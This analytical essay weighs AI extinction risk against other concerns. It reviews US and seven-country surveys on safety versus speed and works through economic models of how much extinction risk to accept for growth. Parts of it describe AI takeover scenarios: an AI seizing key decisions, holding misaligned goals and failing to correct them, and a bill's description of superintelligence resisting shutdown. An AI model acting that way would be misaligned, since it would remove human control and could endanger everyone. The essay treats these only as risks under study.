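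The claim may also be about institutions. A legislature has a limited number of hearing days, and a foundation that funds research on AI takeover can't spend the same money on studying biased software. The 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* makes this distinction and cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can hide documented harms. Hoes and Gilardi's participants could raise one rating without lowering another, so their experiments don't show what happens when attention or money is limited. Hoes was careful on this point, telling the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

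*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looks at how such a distraction might work. One suggestion is that talk of extinction creates hype, which attracts investment and draws attention away from current harms, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the talk. Another is that technology executives talk about distant dangers to avoid rules on their existing products. That could happen, especially if they discuss only systems that don't exist yet and play down current harms. However, companies also worry openly about immediate harms that could damage their brands.

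Warnings about extinction from AI surged in September during the 2026 campaign, but the AI issue that candidates campaigned on was local data centers. Concern about extinction did not displace every local concern. To find out whether it displaces work on present harms inside governments, researchers would need to track budgets, staff and hearings over several years.

### Does it fail to mobilise people?

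Talk of extinction has a poor record so far of reaching the general public. Trippenbach and colleagues point to Google searches for "AI extinction", which peaked when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in 2023 but stayed rare. Searches for "AI suicide" rose far higher in August 2025, after news coverage of the death of a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them. Search data can show curiosity, but people who search for a subject may never act on it.

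But a movement doesn't need most of the public. Even 2% of registered voters in the United States is more than three million people. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that warnings of mortal danger moved the existing AI safety community to act, though they consider its members unusual. Their maximum difference test was designed to find the message with the widest appeal, so it would miss one that doesn't move most people but persuades one in a hundred to give up their weekends.

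Trippenbach and colleagues propose to campaign on jobs and children instead, and hope this will lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. For instance, a law passed after a teenager's suicide might require tests before any powerful system's release. But legislators could stop at age limits for chatbots, which would do nothing about a system that escapes its developers' control. Trippenbach and colleagues recognise this danger, and say campaigners would have to deliberately link concerns about jobs and children to catastrophic risks.

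## What people choose when safety has a cost

Although voters rank AI far below the cost of living as an issue, Americans choose safer AI over faster AI by at least three to one when pollsters ask. This holds even when the alternative is leading the world in AI. But pollsters nearly always describe the tradeoff as slower AI development, and many respondents don't expect faster AI to benefit them.

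### The costs that pollsters name

The table sorts eight questions asked of Americans by what they would give up by choosing the cautious answer. The Reuters/Ipsos figures come from an online poll of 1,277 adults that ended on September 20, 2026, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Vigers and Lall report Gallup's 2025 survey in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, and The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* covers that year's Axios Harris poll. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* covers a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports the innovation question from Quinnipiac University's late September 2026 poll of 1,202 adults. The AP-NORC figures come from the Los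 Angeles Times.

| Cost named | Poll | Cautious answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | AP-NORC, 2026 | 64%: AI is developing too fast | 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| None | Reuters/Ipsos, 2026 | 55%: slowing AI development would be good | 13% bad |
| Slower AI | Quinnipiac, 2026 | 86%: require companies to meet independent safety standards | 9% opposed |
| Slower AI | Gallup, 2025 | 80%: keep rules on AI safety and data security | 9% develop AI as quickly as possible, with fewer rules |
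| Slower AI | Axios Harris, 2025 | 77%: companies should get AI right | 23% develop it fast, despite errors |
| A lost lead | Quinnipiac, 2026 | 81%: safety matters more | 14% staying at the forefront of innovation |
| A lost lead | Reuters/Ipsos, 2026 | 73%: safe and responsible development matters more | 23% staying ahead of the rest of the world |
| A lost lead | Fox News, 2025 | 8 in 10: develop AI carefully | 2 in 10 develop it rapidly, to stay ahead of countries like China |

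Among the same Reuters/Ipsos respondents, the cautious share of those who took a side fell slightly when caution had a stated downside, from 81% for a slowdown to 76% for safety over staying ahead. As a share of all respondents, it rose from 55% to 73%. Most of that increase comes from people who had not taken a side on the slowdown. On that question, 32% were unsure or didn't answer, compared with about 4% on the choice between safety and the lead.

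More people seem to object to losing a lead than to slower AI. Only 9% rejected the cautious answer when Quinnipiac and Gallup gave slower AI as the drawback, but between 14% and 23% did when the drawback was falling behind. The Axios Harris poll is an exception, with 23% preferring speed, but its two answers add up to 100%, so respondents probably couldn't say they were unsure. The questions also differ in other ways, so the results suggest at most that rivalry changes the minds of perhaps one American in ten.

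Poll questions that don't mention a cost are the hardest to interpret. The share who say AI development is moving too fast is 64% in AP-NORC's poll, 71% in an Economist/YouGov poll reported in TechRadar's *most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast*, and six in ten among voters in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast for Congress might be just as satisfied if Congress moved faster instead. Others have worries about AI that are unrelated to its pace. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque, told the Associated Press that AI could make people lazy and weaken personal connections, but that the speed didn't really bother her.

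News coverage may have raised the September figures. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents had been following reports that leading AI firms wanted development to slow down. But the Gallup, Axios Harris and Fox polls found similar majorities for caution in 2025, before the Hugging Face attack and before the companies' leaders changed their position.

### How attractive the fast option sounds

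The forced choices in several of these polls are less fair because the less popular option sounds bad. Axios Harris respondents who wanted fast progress had to accept "rushing" and the risk of mistakes, so it is surprising that 23% did. In Gallup's survey, the fast option meant fewer rules on data security as well as on AI safety. Someone who cares only about who can see their medical records could therefore have been among the 80% who chose the other option, and Gallup didn't ask which rules people wanted to keep.

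Fox News asked voters a more balanced question, which gave managing risks to the United States as a reason for caution and staying ahead of countries like China as a reason against it. Eight in ten still chose the careful approach. This is probably the best evidence that majority support for caution doesn't depend on a poorly worded alternative.

Poll questions written by campaigners need to be read with more care. The AI Policy Institute is a non-profit that advocates "a more cautious path" in AI, according to TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*. In June 2024 it asked 1,040 Americans to choose between "taking a careful controlled approach" and "moving forward on AI as fast as possible" to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The institute described the careful approach as having the benefit of keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries.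 In both parties, 75% preferred the careful approach.

The AI Policy Institute's newer survey, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), found that 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Few people would reject an off switch that required no sacrifice. But developers might have to give up some useful capability to guarantee one, and voters told this might answer differently.

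Still, sponsorship doesn't seem to explain why most people choose safety over speed. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, which wants the United States to stay competitive in AI and would, if anything, favour speed. Yet 80% chose safety in that survey, slightly more than the 75% in the campaigners' poll.

Mentioning China may affect older voters more than younger ones. When Fox asked only about pace, voters aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to say the use of AI was moving too fast. When Fox mentioned China, the under-30s were more cautious. The Axios Harris poll, which didn't mention a rival country, found 91% of baby boomers in favour of getting AI right, compared with 74% of Generation Z and 63% of millennials. These results are consistent with rivalry influencing older people, but young people may also have become more worried over time. By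 autumn 2026, AP-NORC found more concern about pace among people under 30 than among those over 60, using a question that didn't mention China.

### Wanting safety and the lead

Many Americans want both of the things that these polls ask them to choose between. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), 69% of Quinnipiac's respondents thought it important to stay ahead of China. Since 81% of the same people put safety above staying at the forefront of innovation, at least half must have held both views. The overlap is at least 59% in Gallup's survey, where 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. CBS News also found in September 2026 that Americans wanted AI companies to slow down but wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China.

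When people rate each goal separately, far more prioritise controlling AI than competing with China. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. About half rated promoting innovation as extremely or very important, and slightly fewer gave competing with China that rating.

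People could consistently want the United States to slow down and stay ahead if both countries slowed down together. Some could also be counting on a comfortable American lead, though Gallup found that only 12% thought the country was pulling ahead in AI, while 22% thought it was falling behind. Others may not have considered what happens if only one country slows down. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah, has considered it and isn't persuaded by the argument she summarised to the Associated Press as "Well, they're doing it, so we have to do it."

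None of these pollsters asked whether people would still want a slowdown if China refused to join. Reuters/Ipsos came closest, but it asked which goal was more important, and people can call safety more important while assuming that the country will achieve both goals. In 2024 the AI Policy Institute gave respondents an option that avoided the problem of China refusing. Half wanted the United States to use its advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, through "safety restrictions and aggressive testing requirements", and 23% wanted it to race ahead of China. The question didn't include an explanation of how the United States would impose such restrictions on China.

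### Slow down, pause or ban

Support for slowing AI is much broader than support for stopping it. In September, Quinnipiac gave people four options for what American AI companies should do. Of those polled, 47% wanted the companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until it is possible to evaluate their safety. The other 23% chose one of the two remaining options or gave no opinion.

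Politico's poll, taken about ten days earlier, had no option between pausing and continuing. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 48% wanted to pause AI development, 31% wanted it to continue, and 22% didn't know. If 30% of Politico's respondents would have stopped AI development, as in Quinnipiac's poll, at least 18 of the 48 percentage points must have come from people who would have chosen a slowdown if offered one. The other supporters of a slowdown presumably chose to continue or said they didn't know.

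The parties disagree more about a pause than about caution in general. Among Kamala Harris's voters, 58% wanted a pause and 28% did not. Donald Trump's voters were almost evenly split, with 44% in favor and 40% against. Only 13% of Harris voters and 16% of Trump voters were undecided, so people who voted for neither must have been much less sure. In Gallup's survey, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted to keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly as a result.

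Support for a pause was higher in YouGov's 2023 polls, between 57% and 69%, but those questions were about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI. The 2026 question was about a pause of unspecified length on AI development as a whole, which is a bigger request, so the lower figure doesn't show that opinion has changed.

The highest figures come from campaigners. A Future of Life Institute survey (2025) found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause "until safety is proven", and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. At least a third must therefore have supported both, perhaps because they wanted a pause first and slow development afterwards, or because both sounded safe.

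How long a pause lasts depends heavily on the condition for ending it. Quinnipiac's wording stops development until it is possible to evaluate safety, a condition companies might be able to meet within months. Proving that a system is safe is a far higher standard, and engineers don't meet it for cars or aeroplanes either. Some people who support the institute's pause may expect it to last a year, while others may expect it to be permanent.

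The Future of Life Institute also asked about "expert-level" AI, which would match human specialists, and superhuman AI. For expert-level AI, 17% said that nobody should ever develop it and 40% wanted to halt it until it is proven safe and controllable, a total of 57%. For superhuman AI, 64% wanted it delayed until scientists agree that it is safe, or never developed. The two totals are only seven points apart, although most arguments about extinction centre on superhuman AI, so many respondents seem to have been reacting to advanced AI in general. Only 5% wanted either kind developed as quickly as possible.

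In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and to halt "advanced" AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules. In a poll of over 1,300 likely voters by the progressive firm Data for Progress, more than two-thirds agreed with the proposal, according to Common Dreams. The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause, so the result doesn't show how many people support each. The bill also describes superintelligent programs as able to resist human attempts to shut them down, which few voters would want to defend.

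Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute, told TIME in 2024 that voters don't see stopping AI as an option but also think it's risky to give companies free rein, so they overwhelmingly choose a "third path" of development with guardrails. Quinnipiac's 47% fits that description. But some people choose the middle of any list because it seems reasonable, and "slow down" could mean a month of extra testing before each release or a decade's delay.

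People who agree on caution also disagree about who should enforce it. In the December 2025 Fox News poll, 28% wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Gallup found that 72% favoured safety tests by independent experts, while far fewer favoured tests by the government or by the companies. A voter who prefers safety to speed might still vote against a safety law because she distrusts the agency in charge of it.

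### A seven-country experiment

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random. The survey company Dynata recruited 14,239 adults in December 2025, about 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. It used quotas to match each sample to the country's population on age, gender and education.

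Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. Every proposal had three features:

- its purpose, which was either to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" or to strengthen technological innovation in AI
- who would develop it, either government authorities or technology firms
- whether it would apply nationally or internationally

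A respondent might have to choose between a national safety rule written by technology firms and an international innovation rule written by governments, and then rate both from 1 to 7. One choice can't show which feature mattered to him. But because the survey combines features at random, safety proposals are no more likely than innovation proposals to come from governments or to apply internationally. If people choose safety proposals more often on average, safety must be the reason.

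Respondents chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. Each purpose appeared in half of all proposals, so people picked about 56% of the safety proposals they saw and 44% of the innovation proposals. This gap was about four times as large as the gaps for government over firms and for international over national rules. It was similar across the workplace, policing and warfare, even though respondents had just read that AI could bring an advantage on the battlefield.

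The 12 points somewhat understate the preference for safety. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so respondents could not express a preference between safety and innovation. The figures imply that safety beat innovation in about 60% of the remaining pairs.

That is still much weaker than the 80% or so in the American polls. Lundgren and Tallberg described both purposes neutrally and told respondents about the benefits of AI as well as its risks, which may have made innovation more attractive. Respondents also had other features to consider. And some people answer surveys like this at random, which pulls any result towards an even split. The researchers included an attention check that asked respondents to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok" in a question about news sources, but they kept those who failed it in the main analysis. They report that excluding them doesn't change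 the conclusions. The true strength of the preference probably depends on how much else people are considering when they choose.

The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and modest in India. Chinese respondents also leaned toward safety, but the gap was not statistically significant. If they had no preference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time, and researchers usually look for less than 5%. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether the Chinese public prefers safety, though any preference is probably small.

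Chinese respondents were among the most supportive of regulating AI in general, along with those in Britain and the United States. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India put more weight on growth driven by technology. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. China and the United States were the only two countries whose respondents didn't favour international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national ones, and Americans had no clear preference. An agreement for both countries to slow down together would let Americans have both safety and a lead, but it would need support from these two publics.

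People who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally preferred safety more strongly, while left-right ideology made no difference. In an exploratory comparison, elites also preferred safety to innovation overall, but less strongly than other respondents did. Lundgren and Tallberg define elites as people with high education, high income and a managerial or professional job, so the group includes dentists and bank managers as well as policymakers. These people may expect to gain more from innovation, or may feel better protected if something goes wrong.

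The experiment is the most careful study of how people choose between safety and innovation, but it measures which goals they want regulation to serve. The harms in its three topics include job loss, biased policing and weapons that escape human control. It has no question on extinction, and people who choose a safety proposal don't have to give up a stated amount of innovation or income.

### As safe as flying

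Researchers can also ask how safe AI must be for people to accept it. In an Australian survey, 94% of respondents wanted AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. The researchers estimated that the current danger is at least 4,000 times greater than that standard allows.

The 94% is easy to believe, because hardly anyone would choose to live with a technology more dangerous than an airliner. But it is weak evidence about trade-offs, since people can ask for a high standard without giving anything up.

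The 4,000 depends on a forecast of AI risk, so it is not a measure of public opinion in the same way. Any estimate of how many times safer AI must become requires dividing one risk by another. The risk of flying comes from accident records, but the risk of an AI catastrophe can come only from forecasts, which vary enormously. Suppose an analyst starts from a 3% chance of extinction, the median among AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament, and arrives at a multiple of 4,000. With the same safety standard and the superforecasters' 0.38%, the multiple would be about 500. With the 1 in 30 million that college graduates gave when they answered in odds, AI would already be more than 200 times safer than the standard requires.

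The safety standard is also open to interpretation. The risk of one flight is much smaller than the yearly risk for someone who flies every week, and the analyst has to decide which to compare with AI. People who accept a tiny chance of dying in a crash also might not accept the same chance of everyone dying at once. A crash leaves almost everybody else alive, and passengers choose to board, so people might want AI to be much safer than flying. The survey is good evidence that Australians want a strict standard, but how far AI falls short of it depends mostly on whose forecast one believes.

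### Slower AI is not lower income

In all these polls, choosing safety means accepting slower AI, a lost lead or less innovation. Many respondents may not see that as a sacrifice. Just over half of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and only 11% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll said it was having a positive effect on society. Someone who expects AI to take her job, for example, may want slower development for its own sake as well as for safety.

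The most informative respondents would be people who expect to benefit from AI and still choose safety. Gallup's results give some indirect evidence about this group. Among those who favoured keeping the safety rules, 30% trusted AI at least somewhat to make fair decisions, compared with 56% of those who wanted maximum speed. So a good number of people who trust AI would accept slower progress, though they may not expect AI to raise their pay.

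Opposition to data centers comes a little closer to a real economic sacrifice. The Straits Times notes that building them is boosting the economy, and 72% of Quinnipiac's respondents would oppose one in their own community, up from 65% in March. But people who object to noise and higher electricity bills may think the profits go elsewhere.

A brief search found no survey that measured how much income, employment or national output people would give up, or how long a delay in cures they would accept, to lower AI risk. Economists have proposed amounts that a survey could test. For example, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* suggests that spending 5% of American GDP a year, or a little under $5,000 a person, could be justified. In one scenario in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), it would be worth giving up 70% or more of yearly consumption to remove a 10% risk of immediate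 extinction.

Contingent valuation is a well-established method for asking such questions. Researchers use it to value public goods that have no market price. *Willingness to pay for basic research* (2016) applied it to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, whose discoveries most taxpayers will never use. Respondents hear a specific price and answer yes or no, as in a referendum, which is easier than coming up with a sum themselves. Researchers give different people different prices to see how support falls as the price rises.

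For AI, a question might read as follows:

> Suppose experts agree that there is a 1 in 100 chance that AI will cause human extinction in the next 20 years. A proposed law would slow the development of the most powerful systems and lower that chance to 1 in 200. It would also slow economic growth, leaving your household's income $1,000 a year lower than it would otherwise be. Would you vote for or against this law?

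Other respondents, chosen at random, would see $100, $5,000 or $10,000 instead. If 80% voted for the law at $100, 50% at $1,000 and 20% at $5,000, the typical household would be willing to pay about $1,000 a year.

Researchers would also need to vary the size of the benefit. Some respondents should hear that the law lowers the risk from 10 in 1,000 to 9 in 1,000, a reduction only a fifth as large. If they are willing to pay just as much for it, they are probably expressing a general dislike of the danger, and a government can't use their answers to decide how much safety is worth buying. Giving some people the same risks as percentages would also be sensible, because the response format strongly affects estimates of extinction risk.

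A conjoint experiment could include several costs at once. Each respondent would choose between pairs of policies such as these, with the values varied at random:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction from AI within 20 years | 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 |
| Household income | As expected | $2,000 a year lower |
| New cancer treatments | Arrive as expected | Arrive three years later |
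| Most advanced AI | United States | China |

Suppose halving the risk makes people 8 percentage points more likely to choose a policy, and every $1,000 of lost annual income makes them 4 points less likely to choose it. They would then be willing to give up about $2,000 a year to halve the risk. The same calculation would show how many years they would wait for a cancer treatment for the same reduction in risk, and whether they mind losing money more than losing the lead to China.

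Even good answers to these questions would have weaknesses. Respondents don't actually have to pay, so they may agree to a price they would refuse in practice. Some would vote against the law because they think AI companies should bear the cost, however much they value their own survival. Others wouldn't believe the stated risk. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is zero has no reason to pay to lower it, and someone who puts it at 50% may doubt that the law would make any difference. Researchers would therefore need to ask what each respondent believed.

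How a survey describes the loss could also matter. Slower growth mostly means missing out on future gains, which people tend to mind less than losing what they already have. Some respondents might accept their income rising by $1,000 less but reject a new $1,000 tax, even if both left them with the same amount to spend.

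## How economists weigh faster growth against extinction

Economists have tried to estimate how much extinction risk from AI would be worth accepting for faster growth. They infer this from choices people already make, such as how much extra pay they want for a dangerous job, rather than asking people directly. Much of this work builds on a model by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he asks how long a society should run an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill everyone. He published the paper in a journal the next year as *The AI Dilemma* (2024).

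Jones imagines a planner who decides for everybody and tries to maximize people's expected welfare. He cautions in *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from his research institute, SIEPR, that his results are neither predictive nor prescriptive. They are more useful for finding out which assumptions the answer depends on.

### Jones's stopping rule

The planner chooses only *T*, the number of years to use the AI. Each year of use raises consumption per person at rate *g*, from today's level *c₀* to *c₀*e^(*gT*). Each year also carries a risk δ that everyone dies, so the chance of surviving all *T* years is e^(−δ*T*). With *g* at 10% and δ at 1%, people would have a 90% chance of surviving ten years of use, and would then consume 2.7 times as much as they do today.

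Jones simplifies the timing by assuming that all the growth and danger arrive at once, and that the survivors then consume the same amount every year forever. If the planner never uses the AI, consumption stays at today's level. So *T* measures how much to use the AI, although it is easier to think of it as years of use.

Let *u*(*c*) be the welfare, or utility, that a person gets from a year with consumption *c*, and let death count as zero. With *N* people and a discount rate of ρ, the planner chooses *T* to maximise

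> e^(−δ*T*) × *u*(*c*) × *N*/ρ, where *c* = *c₀*e^(*gT*)

The planner's choice does not change *N*/ρ, so *N*/ρ has no effect on the best *T*. A larger population means more lives to lose but also more people to make richer, and these effects cancel out.

Now suppose the planner considers running the AI for one more year. The cost is a probability δ of losing *u*(*c*), the welfare of being alive. The benefit is extra consumption of *g* × *c*, and each extra unit adds *u*′(*c*), the marginal utility of consumption. Another year is worthwhile as long as

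> δ × *u*(*c*) < *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*)

Dividing both sides by δ × *c* × *u*′(*c*) gives

> *u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) < *g*/δ

The planner should stop when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth the AI delivers per unit of risk.

Jones takes today's value of a year of life from American data. The value of a statistical life is typically about $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, the ratio of growth to risk, *g*/δ, is 10. This is more than six, so the planner should start using the AI. People value a year of life more highly as they get richer, and the planner should stop when a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption.

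### Forty years or four and a half

How soon that happens depends on γ, the curvature of utility. With γ = 1 (log utility), doubling someone's consumption adds the same welfare whether she starts at $20,000 or $200,000. With γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

If today's consumption is set to 1, the value of a year of life under log utility is 6 + ln *c*, where *c* is consumption. This value reaches 10 when consumption is about 55 times today's level, which takes 40 years at 10% growth. The chance of surviving those 40 years is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so the planner accepts a roughly one-in-three chance of killing everyone. If people survive, they would consume about 55 times as much as today. By comparison, American output per person has grown only about 18-fold since 1870.

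With γ = 2, the value of a year of life is 7*c* − 1. This is also 6 today, but it reaches 10 after about 4.5 years, when consumption is only 1.57 times today's level. The chance of surviving until then is 96%. With γ = 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years and accepts a risk of about 2%. All these figures match those in Jones's paper.

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, *g*/δ falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so even the planner with log utility, who would use the AI for 40 years at 1% risk, never turns it on.

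### Why richer people have more to lose and less to gain

The table compares the yearly rates of gain and loss from running the AI slightly longer when growth is 10% and the risk is 1%. One unit is the welfare of a year's consumption, valued at today's marginal utility.

| Consumption (today = 1) | Gain, γ = 1 | Expected loss, γ = 1 | Gain, γ = 2 | Expected loss, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.060 | 0.100 | 0.060 |
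| 1.57 | 0.100 | 0.065 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| 54.6 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.002 | 0.070 |

A richer person has a more comfortable life to lose, so the expected loss from extinction rises with income under both log utility and γ = 2. With log utility, 10% growth is always worth the same amount, and the expected loss takes a long time to match that gain. With γ = 2, the gain also shrinks as people get richer, because they spend extra money on things that matter less. Once they are 55 times richer than today, another year of 10% growth is worth almost nothing to them.

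The same reasoning implies that rich and poor people should disagree about how much AI risk to accept. With γ = 2 and 10% growth, someone who consumes half the American average should accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 4%. The limit is 1.7% for someone at the average and 0.8% for someone at twice the average. But extinction would kill all three, so whoever controls the AI chooses the level of risk for the others. Jones told SIEPR that the entrepreneurs who design these systems may tolerate more risk than the average person.

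But the formula becomes unreliable for very poor people. With γ = 2, it gives a negative value to any life with consumption below about $5,700 a year, a seventh of the American average. Billions of people live on less than that and plainly want to stay alive. They need growth more, which is a good reason to expect them to accept more risk, but a curve fitted to average Americans can't show how much more.

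### Unlimited growth and longer lives

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble. When society adopts the AI, everyone dies immediately with probability δ. If they survive, consumption grows faster from then on, and people may also live longer. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2% a year. The planner should adopt the AI if the risk is below a cut-off:

> cut-off = 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI, if all goes well)

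When γ = 2, even unlimited growth is worth little because each person's yearly utility is 6 today and can never exceed 7, however rich she becomes. Jones assumes that 1% of people die each year and sets the discount rate, after subtracting the birth rate, at another 1%, so future welfare loses weight at 2% a year. Summed over all future years, welfare per person alive today is 325 without AI and 341.7 if AI brings 10% growth. The cut-off is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

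If AI makes everyone infinitely rich on the first day, an outcome Jones calls a singularity, welfare rises only to 350. Utility cannot exceed 7, and people were already most of the way to that maximum. The cut-off in this case is 7.1%.

The table gives the highest one-off extinction risk that the planner would accept.

| What AI delivers | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35.0% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
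| Infinite consumption | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the mortality | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption and half the mortality | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

When γ is 1 or less, utility has no upper limit, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this implication unappealing, and it is a good reason to doubt log utility (γ = 1) at very high levels of consumption.

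Lower mortality has a much larger effect than growth when γ is 2 or 3. If AI cures enough diseases to cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, life expectancy in the model doubles from 100 to 200 years. People gain years of life rather than more consumption in each year, so the limit on yearly utility doesn't restrict the benefit. A summary of Jones's lecture at Markus’ Academy, a Princeton seminar series, describes the choice as "lives vs lives". Longer lives would account for most of the effect. With γ = 2, Jones's formula gives a cut-off of about 26% if mortality halves and growth doesn't increase.

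Halving mortality is an ambitious assumption, however. If AI reduced mortality by only a tenth, the cut-off would be about 10%, still double the figure for growth alone. The model also leaves mortality at 1% forever if society refuses the AI. But doctors would keep finding new treatments, and narrower AI systems could help them without the same danger, so the planner should count only the extra years of life that the dangerous system adds.

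Giving more weight to the future can either lower or raise the cut-off. Jones tries a discount rate 1.45 percentage points lower than in his main case. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, the cut-off falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because the future that could be lost is worth more. If AI also halves mortality, the cut-off rises from 30.4% to 91.2%, because the benefits of longer lives continue for centuries. Part of that increase depends on how much people not yet born should count, because Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality leads to a larger population.

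Forecasters' estimates fall on both sides of these cut-offs. With γ = 2 and no medical benefit, the forecasting tournament's median estimates from superforecasters (0.38%) and AI experts (3%) are both below the 4.9% cut-off. With γ = 3, the cut-off is 1.9%, and the experts' median is above it. The comparison is rough because the forecasters estimated the risk over many decades, whereas Jones's planner faces all of it on one day.

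### Growiec and Prettner's scenarios

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner drop the assumption that extinction must happen at once. They study AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people, and divide the route to disaster into four steps:

1. Developers build such an AI.
2. It takes over the most important decisions, and people can no longer interfere.
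3. Its goals conflict with human welfare from the start.
4. If its goals are good at first, they later turn out to be mistaken, and the AI doesn't correct them.

Disaster follows from the first three steps together, or from the first, second and fourth. If each step has a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the total risk is about 19%. Very different beliefs can produce a similar total. Someone who is certain that developers will build the AI, gives it a 30% chance of taking over, and puts the last two steps at 30% and 50% gets about 20%. That person thinks disaster is most likely to be avoided because people stay in control, while someone who expects a takeover thinks avoiding it depends on the AI having good goals.

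Growiec and Prettner describe five ways an AI takeover could end badly. The AI might not care about people at all. Its goals might leave out something people need, such as fresh water, or include something that kills them, such as an addictive new drug. Rapid growth might have side effects that build up until they are lethal. The AI might also stop working after people have forgotten how to run the economy without it.

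They then compare a world without a takeover, where consumption grows by 1.75% a year, with one where AI is in charge and growth is much faster. In their main case, growth after the takeover is 30%, the discount rate is 3% and γ is 1.5. The planner would accept the AI only under these conditions:

- If extinction is certain, it must come at least 196 years after the takeover.
- If the danger is immediate and happens only once, the risk must be below 0.28%. (One passage gives 0.0028%, but the table and the summary both give 0.28%.)
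- If there is a 0.003% risk of immediate extinction, the chance of a delayed extinction after 50 years must be below 1.2%.
- If the yearly danger keeps rising as people get richer, the planner never accepts the AI.

A planner who cares about people would still accept certain extinction if it came late enough, because the planner discounts the future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, everything that happens more than 196 years from now has only 0.28% of the total weight. Losing it is about as bad as a 0.28% chance of losing everything today, so the 196-year limit and the 0.28% limit imply roughly the same expected loss. The earliest acceptable date is 613 years after the takeover at a discount rate of 1%, and 118 years after it at 5%.

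As in Jones's model, the result depends heavily on γ, and much less on the speed of growth once γ is above 1. With log utility (γ = 1), the planner would accept extinction after 42 years. With γ = 1.5, raising growth from 5% to 40% shortens that time only from 228 years to 194.

The planner in *The Economics of p(doom)* is far more cautious than Jones's, mostly because it places a higher value on life. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption relative to a subsistence level, below which life has no value, and don't fit their utility function to what people pay for safety. Their tables imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level, possibly because yearly consumption was entered in dollars and subsistence was set at $1 a year. This ratio makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model.

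If a year of life is worth six years of consumption and everything else stays the same, the planner would accept extinction after about 63 years instead of 196, or a one-off risk of about 16% instead of 0.28%. The superforecasters' 0.38% is above Growiec and Prettner's limit but far below this one. Growiec and Prettner's scenarios are an improvement on a single gamble, but their low limits shouldn't count for much without evidence that people value their lives as highly as those limits require.

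Their calculations also leave out a middle option between the two worlds they compare. They argue that growth can't explode while people still make the big decisions, because human decisions are too slow, but they describe a world in which people keep control of a powerful AI and growth rises moderately. If that world is achievable, a planner could reject a takeover without settling for 1.75% growth.

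### Which inputs come from data

The value of life and γ have some basis in evidence about how people behave, while *g* and δ are assumptions. The next table uses Jones's simple model and changes one input at a time from his main case. It gives the years of use and the total extinction risk that the planner would accept.

| Change | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Main case (*g* = 10%, δ = 1%, value of life = 6) | 40 years, 33% | 4.5 years, 4% |
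| Value of life = 3 | 70 years, 50% | 10 years, 10% |
| Value of life = 12 | No use | No use |
| *g* = 20% | 70 years, 50% | 5.5 years, 5% |
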